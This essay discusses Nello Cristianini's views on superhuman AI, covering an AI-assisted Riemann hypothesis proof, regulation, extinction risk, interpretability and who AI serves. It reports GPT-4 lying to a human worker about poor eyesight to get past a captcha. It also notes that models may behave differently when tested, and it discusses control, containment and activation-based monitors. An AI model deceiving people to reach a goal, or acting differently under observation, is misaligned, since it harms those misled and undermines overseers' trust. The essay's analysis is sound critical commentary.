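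### Better at our tasks, or at tasks we can't conceive

A machine could surpass us by doing our own tasks much better than we do, or by doing tasks we can't conceive of. Donghi finds both ideas in the final part of *Sovrumano*, and we would need different evidence to recognise each.

Cristianini illustrates the limits of any one mind with his cat. She doesn't understand quantum mechanics, but she hears the postman coming before he does and sees the mice at the bottom of the garden. Machines already have senses we lack. Some have hyperspectral vision, which separates light into many more bands than our eyes can, and others detect wi-fi networks.

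The cat hears the postman before Cristianini does, but he understands what she is hearing, and a microphone would let him hear it too. No instrument would help her understand quantum mechanics, because she lacks the concepts. Hyperspectral cameras and wi-fi detectors are like the cat's hearing. They extend our senses, and the engineers who designed them can turn their signals into pictures and numbers that we understand, so they give little reason to think that machines have ideas we couldn't grasp.

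It isn't obvious how anyone could test for such ideas. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* describes a test meant to rely less on human-centred tasks. The language models tested mostly repeated the question instead of finding a general rule, and newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. Those models predate the advances of 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from the results. The test is also limited because its designers had to be able to conceive of the tasks and recognise a good answer.

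Cristianini told Feltri that he half-jokingly uses "the residue" to mean what remains once machines have taken over everything they can. There is a residue on both sides, since machines will have abilities that we can't follow and we will have some that they never acquire. He wants us to work out now which abilities are ours, because our identity and our jobs may depend on it.

This is a surprising claim from a critic of "yes, but". "There are things we can do that machines never will" repeats the argument from disabilities that Turing described, that a machine will never do X, without specifying X. Cristianini insists that anyone who thinks people unbeatable should explain why, but he gave Feltri no example of a human ability that machines will never have. His principle that every intelligence has limits doesn't supply one either, because it implies only that any machine will fail at something.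 People might fail at the same thing, or another machine might succeed. Pasquinelli also thinks that progress in AI makes us more aware of the abilities that distinguish us from machines, but he worries that we end up thinking too much about which of our skills a technology monopoly will mechanise next.

### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than a year and a half to read at one line per second, eight hours a day.

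Sky TG24's *AI, superintelligenza e quei i risultati oltre la comprensione umana* (2026) asks how we can validate AI results that seem to go beyond human abilities. The Riemann proof could be validated because Alpöge had released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is much less work than following the proof. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so people could know that the result was true before they understood why.

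Unsolved problems such as the Riemann hypothesis avoid the main weakness of Humanity's Last Exam, which could only use questions whose answers were already known. When checking a solution is much easier than finding one, people can recognise work that is better than their own. Similarly, an experiment can show whether a predicted protein structure is right. Legal strategies and economic policies are much harder to check, because we may have no reliable test that is independent of our own judgement.

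Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is strong evidence that machines can surpass us at our own tasks, because mathematicians had chosen the problem, worked on it for more than 160 years and agreed on what would count as a solution. It is also good evidence that machines have reached OpenAI's fourth stage, innovators, although Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

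The case for tasks that we can't conceive is much weaker. People could state the question, and they designed the rules of logic that Lean uses to check proofs. The length of the proof doesn't show that its ideas are beyond us, either. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed it too. Reading it at one line per second would take about 21 hours. Understanding it will take far longer, but mathematicians can start. If they worked on it for decades and still couldn't explain why the result was true, that would be better evidence of a mind whose ideas we can't grasp.

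## What does he conclude about control and risk?

Cristianini wants people to regulate intelligent machines, not switch them off. In December 2023, Schiaffonati asked him why going back would be irresponsible. He answered that it would also be impossible, because we have already got rid of part of the infrastructure that AI replaced and our competitors have no reason to give the technology up. He said it would be irresponsible because AI brings huge benefits in medicine and education, and gives people free services such as translation. He added that licences and inspections are not taboo, though he didn't say who should issue the licences or what the inspectors should look for.

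Good rules will be hard to write. Cristianini (2023) argues in *To understand AI’s problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* that most of AI's problems come from the three shortcuts that made it work.

| Shortcut | What it replaced | Problem it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding statistical patterns in data | Writing explicit rules | Nobody can inspect the reasons for a decision, so it is hard to check that it was fair |
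| Harvesting data from the web | Creating data for training | The machine runs on people's personal data |
| Watching what users do | Asking them what they want | The machine learns what people click on, even if it harms them |

In 2023 Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT, complaining that its makers had gathered personal data from the web without a legal basis and that its answers contained errors. Cristianini thought this could have become a serious challenge to the whole approach, but the dispute ended with disclaimers and new terms and conditions. He suspected that later disputes might end the same way.

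The case shows why his slogan, "good laws, not doomsaying", is hard to apply. A law that forbids one of the shortcuts comes close to switching the machines off, while a law that requires a disclaimer changes very little. The European Union's AI Act, approved in June 2024, takes a middle course. *L'algoritmo, la scimmia e lo specchio* (Fontanin, 2024) explains that the Act sorts uses of AI by their effect on people. It prohibits some uses and attaches obligations and checks to others, for instance in health and education. In January 2024, Cristianini told Anthony that he was "very optimistic" because, unlike with the environment, we were acting before we had ruined things.

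### A machine that obeys to the letter

His main worry about control comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener compared machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death. In a passage of *La scorciatoia* that Bonasera quotes, Cristianini writes that the damage has been limited so far, but asks how we can be sure that machines won't break basic social norms by doing exactly what we tell them.

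Cristianini gave Anthony the example of a program that recommends short videos to teenagers in order to increase clicks. If, to use invented numbers, a harmless video has a 5% chance of getting a click from a particular teenager and a distressing video has an 8% chance, a program that counts only clicks will always choose the distressing one, and its score won't account for the harm. Subtracting a penalty for harm would reverse the choice if the penalty were worth more than three clicks per hundred showings. But someone has to measure the harm first. Cristianini considers this a job for psychologists and said he didn't see enough studies of it. In 2022, a British coroner partly blamed an algorithm for the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, because it had shown her harmful material that she hadn't asked for.

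Cristianini thinks the problem gets worse when a machine chooses its own intermediate goals. Fontanin mentions a case from *Machina sapiens* in which GPT-4 had to get past a captcha, a test meant to keep programs out of websites. The goal sounded harmless, but GPT-4 lied to a human worker to achieve it, saying that it had poor eyesight. According to Fontanin, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 because he was worried about machines choosing their own intermediate goals.

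### Extinction, pauses and bans

In 2023 a group of AI researchers signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, Cristianini objected that they had given "no tangible scenario" for how it might happen. He favoured reducing any risk and respected the signatories, many of whom he had met. But the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, listed eight broad kinds of risk, and he could connect only one of them, weapons, with extinction. The Center seemed to worry mainly about chemical weapons, which he pointed out are already banned. He said the people who made the claim had to explain the rest.

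The ban on chemical weapons isn't very reassuring, because the worry is that AI will help people who ignore the ban. Cristianini's demand for a specific scenario is more reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his own account of superhuman machines. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Cristianini had written that AlphaGo could beat its creators in ways they couldn't explain.

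However, the chess comparison works only if the machine pursues a goal that conflicts with ours. The captcha lie shows how a small conflict can arise from an innocent instruction. Getting from there to the death of eight billion people takes many more steps, and Cristianini is right that the statement included none of them.

He made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. He wrote that the letter left us alarmed "without any possible actions we can take". This is unfair, since the letter's purpose was to propose an action. He also described it as a pause in deployment, whereas the letter called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. He didn't say whether he would support either kind of pause.

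On 22 October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to an article in Asia Times by one of the signatories. Cristianini doesn't appear to have taken a public position on this ban, and his reasons for not switching AI off don't settle whether it is justified. The point about dependence doesn't apply, because nobody depends on a machine that doesn't exist yet. The point about competitors applies only to stopping alone, and the institute wanted everyone to stop. A ban would also deprive us of whatever good such machines might do, which is probably the objection closest to his own thinking.

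### Control as a research problem

Cristianini told Capocci (2024), in *Sfide di intelligenza artificiale*, that we would need a few more years to learn to control the technology and should be prudent in the meantime. *Machina sapiens* (2024) also says we don't yet have a perfect method for controlling the models' behaviour.

In March 2025 he told Feltri that researchers should calmly approach the questions of how to measure, detect, build, control and contain superhuman machines. He didn't explain the difference between control and containment, but containment matters most when control fails. A bank, for example, controls its cashiers with training and rules, and limits the cash in the till to contain the damage from a dishonest one. He listed building a superhuman machine alongside containing it, whereas supporters of the ban would want researchers to know how to control and contain such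 a machine before anyone built one.

He also gave Feltri a reason to expect control to get harder. Machines have learnt mostly from text on the web, which people can read. In future they will need to collect their own data through robots and cars, and then we will no longer be able to "see" everything they learn.

He compared AI to the steam engine, which drew workers into the cities, created an industrial working class and eventually led to socialism and revolutions. So he expects AI to change the course of history, but the dangers he describes are mostly social and political.

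### Trusting a mind we don't understand

An inspector of AI would need to know what to look for inside a model, or at least how to interpret its behaviour. Cristianini recognised this difficulty in 2023, when he told Schiaffonati that we want machines to save us the effort of understanding, but also want to inspect them so that we can trust them. He predicted that we would probably just accept them, with some anxiety and some loss of autonomy. *Forma mentis* (2026) describes the attempt to do better than that. In his review, Donghi states the book's question as whether we can trust these machines if we don't understand how they think.

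The book opens with the "sunny line" problem from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. A line is sunny if it isn't parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line $x + y = 0$. For a whole number $n$ that is at least 3, the contestant has to cover every point in a triangle with $n$ different lines and say how many of the lines can be sunny. The triangle is made up of all the points $(a, b)$ where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers that add up to at most $n + 1$.

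For $n = 3$ there are six points. Three vertical lines cover them, so the number of sunny lines can be 0. Two vertical lines and a sunny line through the last point also cover them, so it can be 1. It can also be 3, with one line through (1,1) and (2,2), one through (1,2) and (3,1), and one through (1,3) and (2,1). A short check of cases rules out 2.

For larger $n$, the edges of the triangle hold $3(n-1)$ points, and a line that doesn't run along an edge passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along an edge, $n$ lines would cover at most $2n$ edge points, which is too few once $n$ is greater than 3. So one line must run along an edge. It can't be sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with $n - 1$ lines. The answer is therefore 0, 1 or 3 for every $n$.

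The proof depends on noticing that the three directions the new word excludes are exactly those of the triangle's edges. This supports Cristianini's point that the machines had to grasp why the concept mattered as well as what it meant. In this case people could check the proof, so nobody had to trust the machines.

To show how a model works inside, the book describes an experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers Austin. In the passage that Donghi quotes, Cristianini explains that this takes two steps. The word "Dallas" activates a group of artificial neurons that represents Texas. That group then combines with the idea of "capital of" to activate a group that represents Austin.

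The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing the neurons for Texas and activating those for California, and Claude then answered Sacramento. When they activated the neurons for Georgia instead, it answered Atlanta. This is much better evidence than observing that the Texas neurons are active, since they might have been active without affecting the answer. But it doesn't show that Claude reaches every answer this way, and an Olympiad proof needs far more than two steps.

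According to Donghi, Cristianini thinks we have to study whole models at the level of their behaviour. He doesn't expect to understand them by adding up such details, and proposes an "ethology" of artificial systems, by analogy with the study of animal behaviour. The idea builds on his 2023 suggestion to Schiaffonati that we might think of these systems as alien agents with their own goals and character, like the grasshoppers and snails in a garden. He also borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can describe a chess computer as having beliefs and desires if this helps us predict its moves, without settling whether it really has them. *Il manifesto* announced a talk by Cristianini at the Trieste Next science festival on 25 September 2026 under the heading "Inside the mind of artificial intelligence", according to Zazoom's *Nella mente dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

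Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models from the inside, has since shifted its focus away from explaining them fully. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

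This strengthens the case for ethology, which doesn't need a complete account. But models can act differently when they are being tested, so inspectors will probably need the partial internal tools too.

### Do we already know how they work?

Some critics deny that there is a mystery to solve. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that we know the mechanism of neural networks, because we designed and built them, and that it is wrong to call them black boxes.

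Cristianini argues that an explanation has to be at the right level. In a newspaper article of May 2026, he imagined asking a biologist how a bat catches up to a thousand mosquitoes an hour in the dark. The biologist says that the bat is just trying to get energy, but this doesn't explain how it catches them, since a mouse also needs energy and catches none. An ethologist gives a better explanation by describing the bat's sonar, its wings and a brain that processes echoes. Cristianini thinks that saying a language model "predicts the next word" is like the biologist's answer.

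In *Re: Forma mentis*, a message to an Italian mailing list, Pievatolo (2026) objects that Cristianini has confused two kinds of explanation. The biologist explains the bat's purpose, whereas predicting the next word is a mechanism, like the bat's sonar. She is right, but Cristianini's argument still holds if we apply the mouse test. The auto-complete on a phone also predicts the next word, and it can't solve Olympiad problems, so next-word prediction can't explain why language models can. Guest and her colleagues are right that engineers know how they built the networks. But Fontanin reports that GPT-3 consists of 96 identical modules in a row, and nobody could have worked out from a plan like that where a model represents Texas.

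Giacomo Tesio raised a more radical objection in a thread that Attardi (2026) had started on the same list. Tesio says language models are archives of text, compressed with some loss. A prompt that resembles part of the original text makes the program decompress an approximation of that part. He thinks this is simpler than talking about intelligences that hallucinate, since a "hallucination" is just a bad decompression.

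A model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at compressing it. A program that gives the next word a probability $p$ can store that word in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The best way to compress something is often to find the rule behind it. A list of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million lines, but a short program for addition can reproduce it and also compute sums that were never on it.

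Another contributor replied to Tesio with a long list of research, including a paper reporting that models did much better on mathematical word problems when they wrote out intermediate steps. This result isn't decisive, because a longer text might also help a program find the right part of an archive. The Dallas experiment is harder for Tesio to explain, because the researchers changed only an internal representation, not the prompt, and the answer changed to match. Claude must still have stored the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, so memory is part of the explanation. But the machines couldn't have decompressed a proof about sunny lines, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from texts that didn't contain it. If "decompression" includes producing new proofs, it no longer rules out reasoning.

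### Whose goals?

Even a machine that we fully understood and controlled would serve somebody's goals. Bonasera thinks that Cristianini's books bring in politics only when a machine does something incomprehensible and institutions struggle to regulate it. Bonasera wants to ask how algorithms reinforce the existing order when they work as intended. They learn from data produced by an unequal society, and they change working conditions for millions of people and the direction of research funding.

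Fontanin recounts that in 2022 Cristianini gave Google Translate an English sentence about a president, a senator, a nurse and a doctor that didn't indicate anyone's sex. The Italian translation made the nurse a woman and the others men. The program was following the patterns in its data, so better control in the narrow sense wouldn't have helped. Cristianini also told Anthony that accuracy has to be reconciled with equality, privacy and freedom of expression. He is therefore more aware of social effects than Bonasera suggests, but he says much less about labour and investment.

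In *Killer Application*, a response to a conversation between Cristianini and the writer Francesco D'Isa, Berardi argues that the most important question about AI is who owns, funds and develops it. His answer is the armed forces of the great powers. He thinks that intelligent machines kill more efficiently than people because they have no conscience to make them hesitate. Like Cristianini, he believes that competitors won't stop, but he concludes that nothing can prevent a catastrophe.

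Berardi's question is still a good one, although he gives no figures for military funding and the billions that Cristianini described to Feltri came from large companies. Donghi recalls that early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, clashed with Pete Hegseth, the head of the US military department, over the possible use of Claude for mass surveillance and for lethal weapons without human control. Machine ethology couldn't settle that kind of dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what Claude should be for. Licences can limit what an owner may do with a machine, so they might help, but only if the state that issues them isn't also the customer.

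### Human worth

Cristianini bases his view of what should take priority on a claim about human worth. He told Schiaffonati that our value is innate and doesn't depend on being more intelligent, stronger or faster than a machine, on our performance, or on our role in the economy. He offered no argument for this, but most people already apply it to one another and don't think, for example, that a chess champion is worth more than someone who can't play.

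By Cristianini's account, we would be worth as much as before even if machines could do everything we can, though we might lose our jobs and have to revise our picture of ourselves. This makes his later search for "the residue", the things that only people can do, less desperate. He concludes that whenever the needs of people and machines conflict, the machines must adapt to us. For example, the program that recommends videos to teenagers would have to change, and would get fewer clicks as a result. He fears that such conflicts will be very common.
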